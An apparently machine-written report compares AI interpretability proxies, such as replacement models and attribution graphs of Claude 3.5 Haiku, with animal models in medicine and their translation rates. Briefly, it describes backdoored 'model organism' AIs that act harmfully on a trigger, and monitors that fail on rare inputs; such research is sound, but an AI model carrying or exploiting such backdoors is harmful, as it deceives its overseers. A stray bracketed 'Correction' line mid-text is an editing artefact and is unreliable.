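# Surrogate models in AI interpretability and animal models in biomedicine: when findings from a proxy hold for the target

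## Animal models, surrogate models and the terms needed to compare them

A proxy is a system that researchers study in place of another, the target, which they cannot easily study directly. Biomedicine has used animals as proxies for more than a century. *Animal Models of Human Disease* (Green, 2024) puts current use at several hundred million animals a year, about 120 million of them mice and rats. AI interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, also uses proxies. Its researchers build simplified versions of a network, or study a more accessible one instead, because the target is too complex to understand directly or its owner keeps it private. In both fields, a finding applies first to the proxy, and showing that it holds for the target takes further evidence.

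A drug called K-9 is a typical medical case. According to a radio station's news item, WBHP's *Experimental Drug Reverses MS Damage In Mice* (2026), University of Virginia scientists derived it from HIV and hepatitis B medicines, and it reversed multiple sclerosis damage in mice, restoring movement and vision. The hope is to treat patients, but no human trial has yet shown that the drug is safe or effective in people.

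The AI case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the answer. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in a replacement model, a version of Haiku with some components swapped for more readable ones. They drew the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal units were active on that prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the output. The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

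Lindsey and colleagues concluded from the graph that the *replacement model* reasons in two steps. Anthropic's public announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), presents the same finding as one about Claude, which it says combines separate facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". There was some evidence for extending the finding to Claude. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the units for Texas in the original Haiku and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Still, they describe their graphs as hypotheses about Haiku, and they report that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut, which the announcement leaves out. They also found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic has since experimented with such graphs in the alignment assessment of a released model, Claude Opus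 4.6.

From here on, *proxy* means the system researchers study in place of another, and *target* means the system the claim is about. For K-9, the proxy is the mouse and the target is people with multiple sclerosis. For the Dallas graph, the proxy is the replacement model and the target is Haiku.

### Surrogates and exemplars

*Exemplary and Surrogate Models* (Bolker, 2009) distinguishes two uses of animal models that biologists had tended to conflate. An exemplar represents a larger group, as the fruit fly does in invertebrate genetics and the zebrafish does in research on how vertebrate embryos develop. A surrogate substitutes for a specific target that is inaccessible or hard to study, and animal models in medicine are usually of this kind. Rodents are used as both exemplars and surrogates.

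An animal used as a surrogate has to respond to manipulation as its target would, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains, but only in the processes that matter to the study. The K-9 mice can differ from patients in diet and lifespan without weakening the inference, as long as their damaged nervous tissue reacts to the drug as patients' tissue does. An animal used as an exemplar, by contrast, has to be typical of its class. A zebrafish could be a typical vertebrate and still be a poor surrogate for a patient with a particular disease.

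Interpretability researchers rarely draw this distinction, though it applies to their work. The replacement model of Haiku is purely a surrogate, because researchers build it only to study Haiku. They should test it by checking whether a change to its internal units has the same effect as that change has in Haiku, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. A model whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be either an exemplar or a surrogate. It is an exemplar if the conclusion is about language models in general, and it then needs to be typical of them. It is a surrogate if the conclusion is about one company's closed product, and being typical is then not enough to support the conclusion.

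### What is inside a language model

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token that it updates layer by layer. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer has two components that read the stream and add something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

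$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the components added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much any one component contributed.

*Attention* moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determine how much the position takes from each position it can draw on. In the Dallas prompt, any information about Dallas reaches the last word, where the model has to produce the answer, through attention. The *MLP layer* (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ to a longer one, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry (a common choice sets negative entries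 to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. An *activation* is the value that a neuron, or a whole vector of this kind, takes on a particular input.

Most neurons represent more than one thing, and a single neuron is often active for several concepts with no obvious connection. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. A network can use these extra directions to represent concepts, with a little interference between them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several concepts can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

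So researchers look for *features*: directions or units in the activations that respond to a recognisable pattern or concept, such as Texas. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour connected with the concept. The usual way to find features is to approximate an activation vector as

$$h \approx Dz,$$

where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, more numerous than the dimensions of $h$, and $z$ lists how strongly each is active. With that many columns there are generally endless choices of $z$ that reproduce $h$ equally well. Requiring $z$ to be *sparse*, meaning almost all zeros, narrows them down to descriptions short enough to read. The replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, but in models of this type only something like a hundred are active at any one token. A person can go through a hundred labelled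 items. It is worth remembering, though, that researchers impose the sparsity for the sake of readability, on the assumption that the network's own computation has roughly that form.

### The kinds of AI proxy and their biological counterparts

The oldest kind of AI proxy is built without looking inside the network. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a method that queries a trained network on many inputs and builds a decision tree to reproduce its answers. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one decision at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. Both kinds of proxy are judged by their *fidelity*, which is how closely the proxy's measured outputs agree with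 the target's.

Machine-learning researchers call these fitted trees and formulas "surrogate models", a looser use of the word than Bolker's. A decision tree has no Texas feature to suppress, so nobody can check whether it responds to internal changes as the network does. Agreement on outputs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many models can perform almost identically on a task while relying on different features of the data. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point this out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* and warn that explanations fitted after the fact can mislead. The closest equivalent in biology is probably the rabbit that doctors once used as a pregnancy test. Its reaction to a woman's hormones indicated whether she was pregnant, but no one took the rabbit for a model of human pregnancy.

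A *replacement model* keeps much more of the target. It is the original network with its attention layers intact and its MLP layers swapped for transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active layers trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind the Dallas graph, describes the result as a proxy and says that it may use different mechanisms from the original. The graphs themselves come from a *local replacement model*, which is built for a single prompt, with the attention pattern frozen and error terms added so that all the activations match the original's exactly.

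Perhaps the closest animal counterpart to a surrogate model is a mouse carrying a piece of one patient's tumour. Doctors test drugs on the mouse before choosing one for that patient.

[Correction: the paragraph above slipped into the first person. It should read only: "The closest animal is a mouse carrying a piece of one patient's tumour, on which doctors try out drugs before choosing one for that patient."]

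Green mentions animals that stand in for specific patients in this way. Each animal carries the patient's own tumour in a body that is not the patient's. Similarly, the local replacement model keeps the original model's attention pattern but replaces its MLP layers with features. The comparison fails at one point, because error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original perfectly on the chosen prompt, while nothing guarantees that a mouse matches the patient.

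*Open models* that researchers study in place of closed ones are the counterpart of a species such as the laboratory mouse. The mouse is valuable partly because of the standard strains, databases and shared techniques that have accumulated around it, and similar resources are developing around a few open models. With *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), for instance, Anthropic released software that computes attribution graphs on popular open-weights models. Unlike mice and people, two separately trained language models usually have no common ancestor, but they do have similar designs, data and training tasks. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the idea that such models arrive at similar algorithms, but less support for the idea that their internal representations converge.

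A *knockout* is an animal in which geneticists have disabled a gene to learn what it normally does. If disabling a gene turns brown mice white, the gene probably had a part in making pigment. The AI equivalent is a model with a piece of its training left out, such as one that never learned to refuse harmful requests, or one trained only on text from before 1930. To make a *disease model*, researchers start with the illness they want to study and produce it in an animal by whatever means work. Mice do not develop multiple sclerosis naturally, so laboratories induce damage that resembles it.

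Disease models in this sense include *trained model organisms*, AI models that researchers deliberately train to show a known behaviour so that they can test methods on them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to mice with induced diseases and gives the example of models with a hidden "backdoor" that behave harmfully only when a certain trigger appears. The name is awkward because biologists use "model organism" for the species, not the sick individual, so the term on its own keeps its biological meaning here.

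Animal models of disease often reproduce the symptoms of an illness without its cause, and surrogate models in AI have the same weakness. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three conditions for a good AI model organism: it reliably shows the behaviour being studied, it stays about as capable as the model it was made from, and neither its prose nor its activations show obvious signs of artificiality. A model could meet all three conditions and still have acquired the behaviour through a process that would never occur in ordinary training.

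### Validity and distribution

*Internal validity* is whether an experiment supports its conclusion about the system the researchers tested. *External validity* is whether that conclusion holds for another system. If the mice in the K-9 study would have recovered without the drug, the study's conclusion lacks internal validity. If the drug made the mice recover but does not do the same for patients, the conclusion lacks external validity. For the Dallas graph, internal validity depends on whether the path through Texas drives the replacement model's answer, and external validity depends on whether it drives Haiku's.

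Measures that improve a study's internal validity can reduce its external validity. Laboratories inbreed their mice and keep them in uniform conditions so that a difference between two groups is more likely to come from the treatment, but this uniformity also makes the mice less like patients, who vary. Some biomedical researchers now deliberately re-expose laboratory mice to microbes to make them more like patients. Interpretability research faces a similar trade-off when it uses short prompts with one-word answers, which are easy to analyse but not much like a long working session with a deployed model.

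Machine-learning researchers call an input *in-distribution* if it resembles the data used to build or test a system, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. A replacement model can go out of distribution even on an ordinary prompt. Its transcoders were trained on activations from the original network, but once they replace the MLP layers, each later layer receives activations produced by the replacement model. These contain small errors, which Ameisen and colleagues note can compound from layer to layer.

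The inputs can shift too. Barez and colleagues report that tools for monitoring and steering models may work well on familiar inputs but degrade substantially on others. This is a concern for safety because the inputs that people worry about most, such as the trigger for a backdoor, are among the least likely to appear in the data used to fit or score a proxy.

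## How a finding is carried over from proxy to target

Written out in full, the step from a proxy to its target is a short argument:

1. In the proxy, mechanism M produces the effect.
2. The target is like the proxy in every respect that matters to M.
3. So M produces the effect in the target too.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Nearly all the risk of a false conclusion comes from the claim that the target is relevantly alike, called the *likeness premise* from here on, because good laboratory work on the proxy can establish only the claim about the proxy. The K-9 researchers could repeat their mouse experiment a hundred times and be no closer to knowing whether damaged human nerves respond as mouse nerves do. In the Dallas case, anyone can inspect the path through Texas in the replacement model, but whether Haiku's own layers do something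 similar remains an open question.

A finding can fail to carry over even when the proxy closely resembles the target overall. Chimpanzees share about 99% of their protein-coding sequences with people, but Green recounts that chimpanzees infected with HIV in the 1980s and 1990s did not develop the AIDS symptoms that human patients had.

Instead of relying on the premise that the proxy and target are alike, researchers could assume that results carry over unless they know of a reason they wouldn't. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this policy "simple induction" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. In a review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott points out the odd consequence that extrapolation would be better justified when people know less about the two systems, because they would know of fewer differences.

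### LaFollette and Shanks's conditions

LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter from their book on animal experimentation, start from the ordinary pattern of argument by analogy. A model X shares properties $a, \dots, e$ with the thing modelled, Y. X also has property $f$, so Y probably has $f$. As it stands this is too weak, because the shared properties might have nothing to do with $f$. Mice and people both have two ears, which is no help to a cancer researcher. For an animal to count as a *causal analog model*, LaFollette and Shanks therefore require that

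- the shared properties are causal ones;
- they are causally connected with $f$, as its causes or its effects;
- there are no causally relevant disanalogies between the model and the thing modelled.

The ban on disanalogies is the likeness premise in negative form. It is very hard to meet because one unnoticed difference breaks it. A part may be missing, as the gall bladder is in rats, or all the parts may be present but interact differently. The experiment can also introduce a difference, as when researchers give rats a suspected toxin by a route through which people never encounter it. All three have equivalents in interpretability. A transcoder may contain a feature with no counterpart in the original network, or it may have the right features with the wrong influences on one another. A researcher may also push a feature to a strength that it never reaches in ordinary use.

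LaFollette and Shanks think evolution makes such differences likely. Bats and butterflies both fly, but their wings evolved separately, so a shared function is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The organs within an animal have also adapted to one another, so a change in one brings changes in others. It is therefore safe to carry a finding between partly similar species only if the parts they share work independently of the parts that differ.

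According to LaFollette and Shanks, nobody knows before tests on humans whether an animal meets the condition. To have grounds for the inference, researchers would need to be confident that there are no relevant differences, which requires knowing the mechanism in people. If they already knew the mechanism, they would not need the animal. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

Animals can still be useful despite this objection. LaFollette and Shanks also recognise *hypothetical analog models*, which suggest mechanisms for researchers to test in the target. These models can help even if they differ from the target in many ways. *Evaluating animal models*, a later critique, calls this two-way division flawed and proposes a classification based on scientific practice, though it accepts that the worry about extrapolation has persisted. The division is useful for interpretability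 because Lindsey and colleagues describe their graphs as hypotheses.

### Steel's reply: compare only the stages that might differ

Steel avoids the circle by arguing that researchers can know something about the target without knowing everything. His method, *comparative process tracing*, has two steps. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the proxy, stage by stage. They then compare proxy and target only at the stages most likely to differ in a way that matters, which they identify from experience with related mechanisms in related organisms. Late stages are especially useful to compare. If every influence on the outcome has to pass through a late stage, an earlier difference matters only if it shows up there, so researchers don't need to compare the earlier stages separately.

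Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that certain moulds produce. Population studies had linked it to cancer in people, but a correlation can have other explanations, and a trial that exposed people to it would have been unethical. Aflatoxin caused cancer in rats but not in mice, so any conclusion about people depended on which animal was the better model.

According to Trott's account of the book, toxicologists compared how the three species process the poison. The early phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though somewhat faster in mice. In the later phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the product of this metabolism bound to DNA at the base guanine, and the cells had unusually many mutations in which an adenine-thymine pair replaced a guanine-cytosine pair. Cultured human cells had the same kind of mutation.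 Steel concludes that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse, although nobody had followed the process from exposure to tumour in a living person.

Steel also proves a theorem about what such a comparison entitles researchers to infer, which Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, summarises. Suppose that X (aflatoxin) promotes Y (cancer) in rats, and that the rat mechanism is "positively consonant", meaning that its various routes from X to Y do not pull in opposite directions. Let $\pi$ be the proportion of people in whom the mechanism from X to Y is present and nothing disrupts it. Then

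$$X \text{ is a positive causal factor for } Y \text{ in humans} \iff \pi > 0.$$

This conclusion gives only the direction of the effect in a population, not its size. Russo objects that it also leaves the mechanism open, since different mechanisms can produce the same probability distributions. That may not matter to a regulator deciding whether to keep aflatoxin out of food, but it is a serious gap for interpretability, because the finding about Dallas and Texas is entirely a claim about how the model gets to "Austin". Consonance is also a strong assumption for a neural network, where a feature can raise an output along one path and lower it along another.

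Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel does not escape the circle. To show that rats and people process aflatoxin alike, he has to cite human studies, which they say make the rat study redundant. This seems hasty. As they themselves complain, the human evidence for the later phase came from blood samples and included no clinical outcomes, so it cannot have replaced the rat study. Blood samples can show that people lack the mouse's defence against the poison, but the rat study was needed to show that an animal without that defence develops tumours.

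Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers may not know whether every influence on the outcome passes through the stage they have chosen to compare. Antiarrhythmic drugs suppress extra heartbeats, which seemed to lead to sudden death after a heart attack, so doctors once had a plausible reason to think the drugs would save lives. In a trial that randomised more than 1,700 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest over ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had caused harm through a mechanism that nobody suspected.

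A transformer has an advantage here because its wiring is fully known. Anything an early layer contributes to the answer must pass through the residual stream at each later layer, taken across all tokens, so researchers can compare the two models there. For a local replacement model, however, a simple comparison is uninformative, because the error terms make the two streams match on the chosen prompt whether or not the features are related to the original computation. The comparison becomes informative only when researchers perturb both models in the same way and check whether they still agree.

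Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but finds it no different in spirit from older accounts of analogy. According to Russo, Steel has conceded that it is a form of analogical reasoning. This seems right. Comparative process tracing reduces the premise that the proxy and target are alike to a few points that researchers can check, but they still have to identify the right points.

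### What entitles researchers to take the step

Philosophers of biology also disagree about where the support for the likeness premise comes from.

Levy and Currie (2015) regard a laboratory organism as a specimen. In their view, a biologist who draws conclusions about insects from fruit flies reasons from a sample to the class it belongs to, and shared ancestry is often the reason to expect the rest of the class to be similar. They contrast this with theoretical models, such as the Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey, which rest on analogies that the modeller knows and states explicitly. They conclude that this kind of inference from specimens is unique to biology.

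Shared ancestry is better evidence that a finding will carry over for some traits than for others. Green notes that many mechanisms of embryonic development are much the same across distant species, while the links between genes and disease, or the way a body breaks down a drug, may not be. She repeats LaFollette and Shanks's warning against a "phylogenetic fallacy", the assumption that related species must share causal mechanisms. Ancestry also can't explain similarities that laboratories create, for instance by giving mice human cells or tissue so that their immune systems behave more like a patient's.

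Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in their book *Model Organisms*, agree that assumptions about ancestry are essential to this research but argue that it involves more than those assumptions. They describe an organism by its *representational scope*, which is the range of other organisms that researchers project its results onto, and its *representational target*, which is the set of phenomena that researchers use it to study. "Target" here means a phenomenon such as cell death, whereas elsewhere in this report it means the system that a claim is about. Biologists studying the roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, identified key genes that control programmed cell death, and later work found corresponding genes in humans. On this account, the standard model organisms are distinctive because their scope and target are both broad, and because whole research communities have worked to make them so.

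These terms are useful for stating a claim exactly, but less useful for showing that it is true. Ankeny and Leonelli say that projecting a result from one species to many others needs empirical justification in each case.

*Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* (Sartori 2023) bases a stricter standard on a general theory of scientific representation. On that theory, a model has features that stand out, and a *key* translates them into features of the target, much as a map's legend translates colours into heights. Sartori distinguishes two kinds of key, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Broad keys are background assumptions about how models of some kind relate to their targets. Local keys map one specific property of the model to one specific property of the target, and only they can support a claim that the model is accurate. An organism's general reputation as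 a model is therefore not evidence that a particular result holds for the target.

A broad key would be that mice are good models of the immune system. A local key would be that a fall in a certain antibody in a certain strain corresponds to a fall in a certain antibody in patients. For the Dallas graph, the broad key is that transcoder features generally correspond to concepts the original network uses. The local key is that this Texas feature corresponds to something in Haiku that does the same job on this prompt. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2026) take a related view in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*. They treat the organism as only the material carrier of a model, and the model proper as the parts that researchers pick out and interpret. In the AI case, the model proper would be the graph and not the whole replacement network.

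Of these accounts, Sartori's is probably the most useful for judging a claim about an AI system. It does not depend on shared ancestry, and it rules out trusting a replacement model's explanation of one unusual prompt just because the model does well on average.

### Willner's three kinds of validity

Scientists tend to ask whether a model is "valid", which can mean several things. In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed judging animal models of depression by their face, construct and predictive validity, and the scheme has since spread through preclinical research. Green defines *face validity* as a likeness in symptoms or other visible traits, *construct validity* as a likeness in the underlying causal mechanism, and *predictive validity* as how reliably the model predicts outcomes that matter for the disease or its treatment. Green adds that a model can predict well even if it doesn't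 much resemble the human body.

Depression is a good test of the scheme because much of the illness consists of what patients feel and report, and rats cannot report their feelings. In the forced swim test, an experimenter puts a rat or mouse in a cylinder of water that it cannot climb out of and times how long it floats without struggling. Many antidepressants shorten this time, so laboratories have used the test to screen new drugs. But the test does not resemble depression closely. It lasts minutes, and a drug can take effect within a day, whereas patients usually wait weeks. Its construct validity is also doubtful, since an animal that stops struggling may just be saving energy.

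Willner and his colleagues later developed a different procedure, chronic mild stress, in which rats spend several weeks exposed to small annoyances such as damp bedding, a tilted cage or lights at the wrong hours. The rats come to drink less sugar water, which researchers interpret as a counterpart of the loss of pleasure in depressed patients. Antidepressants restore the rats' interest over a few weeks. This procedure resembles the illness more closely, and stress does contribute to depression in people. But the extrapolator's circle is still a problem here, because the causes of human depression are too poorly understood for anyone to say how much of the mechanism the rats share.

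Predictive validity requires only a record of successes and failures, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because that record comes from particular cases. Researchers calibrated the swim test on antidepressants that already worked in patients, and most of those act on the same few chemical messengers in the brain. The test's success with those drugs is weak evidence that it will give the right result for a drug that works in some other way.

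The three validities apply fairly well to AI proxies. Fidelity, the agreement of measured outputs or activations, is closest to face validity. Construct validity corresponds to *mechanistic faithfulness*, which is whether the proxy reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the target. A replacement model has predictive validity to the extent that its results predict results in the original, such as what the original will answer when researchers suppress a feature. AI proxies also share the forced swim test's weakness, since a good record on ordinary text is weak evidence about rare inputs.

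### Where the analogy with animals breaks down

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, write that a replacement model is to the production model what a model organism is to the actual organism. In both cases, they say, researchers study a manageable substitute and rely on a similarity that people often question but seldom test. They worry that interpretability researchers accept a transcoder as faithful because its outputs match the original's. If two mechanisms give the same outputs in every test, researchers cannot tell them apart by this criterion, even when the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

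This slightly understates how closely the transcoders have to match the original model. They have to reproduce the outputs of its MLP layers as well as support the right final answer, which is more like an animal matching a human organ by organ than matching in symptoms. But the two models could still get from a layer's input to its output in quite different ways, and the features are supposed to describe how that happens.

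Inferring from a replacement model to the original AI model has the same form as inferring from a mouse to a human, since both inferences assume that the proxy is like the target. The analogy is a less reliable guide to how well anyone can support that assumption. Checking the likeness can require the same knowledge of the target that the proxy was meant to provide, and a replacement model differs from a mouse in ways that affect this circularity.

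Engineers train a replacement model to agree with its target, which makes the circularity worse. If a mouse and a patient respond alike to ten drugs, a shared mechanism is a good explanation, because nobody arranged the matches. They are therefore some evidence that the two will respond alike to an eleventh drug. In a replacement model, training produces the matches, and they would be there whether or not the internal steps were the same. Agreement on new text is better evidence because it shows that the transcoders have learned something general, but a different mechanism could generalise too. Laboratories also engineer mice to be more like people, but they often do it by putting in human genes or cells, which bring some of the human mechanism with them. A transcoder has to learn its own way of producing the layer's output.

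Surrogate models also share no ancestry with their targets, which makes findings harder to carry over. Levy and Currie's justification does not apply to a transcoder, which did not descend from the layer it replaces. Steel's method is also harder to use, because it depends on good guesses about where differences are likely. Biologists base those guesses on long experience with related species, while interpretability researchers have only a few years of comparable cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty with neural networks that stand in for animals or people. Without a common history, it is unclear which class of systems the results should apply to. One philosopher, Hardalupas, would class such networks with "Krogh organisms", species that biologists choose because they make one problem easy to study. The squid is an example, because its giant nerve fibre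 is big enough to take an electrode. A replacement model fits this description well, because researchers want it for its accessible features.

Some AI proxies do have a form of ancestry, though. The replacement model keeps the original's attention layers, and a copy is a closer match than a relative would be. A fine-tuned model, meaning one that researchers have trained further, inherits its starting weights from its parent model. Trained model organisms are therefore related to their parent models in a way that transcoders are not.

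Access to the target, however, strongly favors interpretability. Steel's circle is a problem because researchers can learn only so much by studying the target directly, and in medicine those limits are severe. Anthropic's researchers can read any activation in Haiku, change it, and rerun the same prompt as often as they like. They can test a local key without first knowing Haiku's mechanism. The swap of Texas for California required only a prediction from the graph and a run of the original model.

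Researchers can experiment on Haiku directly, but they use a replacement model because they lack a readable description of what happens inside Haiku, and access to its billions of numbers does not give them one. They draw candidate descriptions from the replacement model and test them on Haiku. Used this way, the replacement model is a hypothetical analog model in LaFollette and Shanks's sense, and the circularity objection does not apply. The objection does apply if someone reports the graph as a finding about Haiku without running the test.

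Šekrst and Geld grant that the test is partly independent of the substitute, since "Sacramento" was the original model's answer, and a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that then fail to appear. But they point out that the features the researchers manipulated still belonged to the transcoder, so the test reduces the problem without removing it. A direction taken from a transcoder might change Haiku's answer without being what Haiku normally uses to reach it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a shortage of aspirin. Finer experiments can narrow this gap, but they have had mixed results. They also take a great deal of human effort for each graph, by Šekrst and Geld's account, which makes them poorly suited to a production model that people use billions of times a day.

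All of this assumes that the researcher has the target's weights. Someone outside the company who studies an open model to learn about a closed one can usually only send the closed model prompts and read its replies. They have even less access to the target's internals than a toxicologist has to a patient's liver, since the toxicologist can at least get cells and blood samples. They therefore can't use comparative process tracing to compare the two models' internal stages.

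## How often animal results hold in people

Researchers who cannot compare a proxy with its target stage by stage can still check how often the proxy's past results have held in the target. The most quoted figure from medicine's long record of such results is 5%, the share of animal-tested therapies that regulators eventually approve, and it is easy to misread.

### From the first animal study to approval

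Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) reached this figure in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* through an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews. They searched three databases for English-language systematic reviews that aimed to assess whether therapies carry over from animals to people. The 122 reviews they found covered 54 diseases and 367 therapies, including surgery and diets as well as drugs. For each therapy, they looked up the first published animal study, the first study in people, the first randomised trial (in which chance decides who gets the treatment), and any approval by the US Food and Drug Administration or recommendation in British or Swiss guidelines.

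Therapies need time to get through this process, so the main figures cover only the 281 whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Of these, 50% had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. For the therapies that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to a human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. These medians leave out therapies that had not yet reached the stage, so they probably underestimate how long a new therapy will take. For 49 therapies, the first animal study appeared after the first human one, so it can't have been the reason for trying the therapy in people.

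Approval rates varied widely between fields. Circulatory disease, including stroke, accounted for 166 of the 281 therapies, and only about 1% of those won approval. Without them, the rate would be roughly one in ten. The rate for cancer was 20%, but that was only three of 15 therapies.

### How 86% agreement and 5% approval can both be true

The same review reports an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems impossible to square with 5% approval. The calculation behind it used 62 therapies, each with at least five published animal studies. Of the animal studies, 79% were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues compared the share of positive clinical studies with the share of positive animal studies for each therapy, and pooled the ratios to get 0.86. (Their methods section states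 the ratio the other way up, but that would give a number above 1.)

Clinical studies came out positive about 86% as often as animal studies did. This doesn't show that 86% of the therapies that worked in animals also worked in people, or that animal studies can tell good therapies from bad ones. Suppose every therapy came out positive in 80% of its animal studies and 69% of its clinical studies. The ratio would be about 0.86 for each therapy, but the animal results wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

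The two figures also cover different therapies. Half of the 281 never reached people, so there is no human result to compare with the animal result. These therapies lower the approval rate but are excluded from the comparison of positive studies.

The standard for success also differs. A clinical study counted as positive if its own authors concluded that the therapy had helped on any outcome, even if it was only a pilot study or a handful of case reports. Approval requires much stronger evidence and also depends on non-biological factors. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026), a review of how scientists responded to the figure, mentions commercial prospects, funding and manufacturing. Sueur criticizes animal testing but still warns against reading the 5% as a direct measure of how often animal models fail.

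Animal and early human results can often appear to agree even when few therapies are approved. Of 100 therapies, 50 might be tested in people and 30 of those might have an encouraging early study, which makes 30 cases of apparent agreement, yet only five might be approved. Ineichen and colleagues suggest that regulators and large trials may be rejecting useful treatments, or that the animal studies and early trials may both be too weakly designed to trust. They lean towards the second explanation, which fits the fall in positive results from 79% to 62% to 50% as the studies get stricter.

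They also expect some bias in the sample, because people may be more likely to review translation in fields where something has already translated. The true rates would then be lower than the reported ones.

### Why published rates run from 0 to 100%

*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) gathered 121 publications that compared results in animals and people numerically. Those publications reported success rates ranging from 0 to 100%.

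Much of the spread comes from differences in what the publications measured. Only 16 dealt with efficacy or with translation in general, while 28 dealt with safety and 77 with pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes and gets rid of a drug. Some reported how often a yes-or-no result matched, and others reported a correlation or how often a prediction landed within a factor of two of the human value. Leenaars and colleagues converted these to percentages, but they point out that 50% does not mean the same thing on each scale. A yes-or-no forecast that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, while a correlation that explains 50% of the variation is quite useful.

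Estimates of how often animal results hold in people can vary with the measure used, even within a single dataset. In 1962, Litchfield compared the side effects of six drugs in rats, dogs and people. From his data, Leenaars and colleagues calculated an overall accuracy of 74%, while the other standard measures ranged from 68% to 79%.

The choice of cases matters at least as much. One publication looked at promising animal findings from highly cited journals. Researchers had tested 16 of them in clinical trials, and 12 had positive results. Another compared six treatments and found that animal and human results agreed for three. A third covered five treatments for pancreatitis and found positive results in 81% of the animal studies and 7.7% of the human studies. None of these is a random sample of animal research. Leenaars and colleagues also judged 81 of the 121 publications to be at high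 risk of bias from their funding or their authors' employers, which could skew the results in either direction.

They suggest that the wide range might mean translational success is unpredictable, though they call their data inconclusive. The range is weak evidence of unpredictability, because it would be just as wide if each type of animal test had a steady success rate and those rates differed from one another. They saw no clear difference between efficacy, safety and pharmacokinetics, or between species, but so many incompatible measures would have made a difference hard to see.

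### Therapies for acute injury

A narrower review avoids some of this mixing. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested new treatments for acute injuries, such as burns or spinal cord damage, in small laboratory animals. About 70% used rats. The reviewers found evidence that the treatments in 251 of the 1,257 studies (20.0%) had progressed to human trials for the same or a related condition. Even the treatments in the most recent studies had 15 years to reach that stage.

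This percentage is a share of studies, so a drug that was studied often is counted many times. The review's classification is also a little odd, because it counts six of the 12 studies of progesterone for brain injury as having progressed, although all 12 concern the same drug.

From the 251 studies, Entwistle and colleagues identified 83 drugs with enough clinical information to classify:

| Regulatory outcome | Drugs | Share |
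|---|---|---|
| First-in-class approval for the injury tested in animals | 3 | 3.6% |
| Approval for that injury, with caveats | 4 | 4.8% |
| Approval for a different condition | 29 | 35% |
| Definite failure in clinical trials | 15 | 18% |
| Still experimental, or no route to approval | 27 | 33% |
| Approval in some countries only | 5 | 6% |

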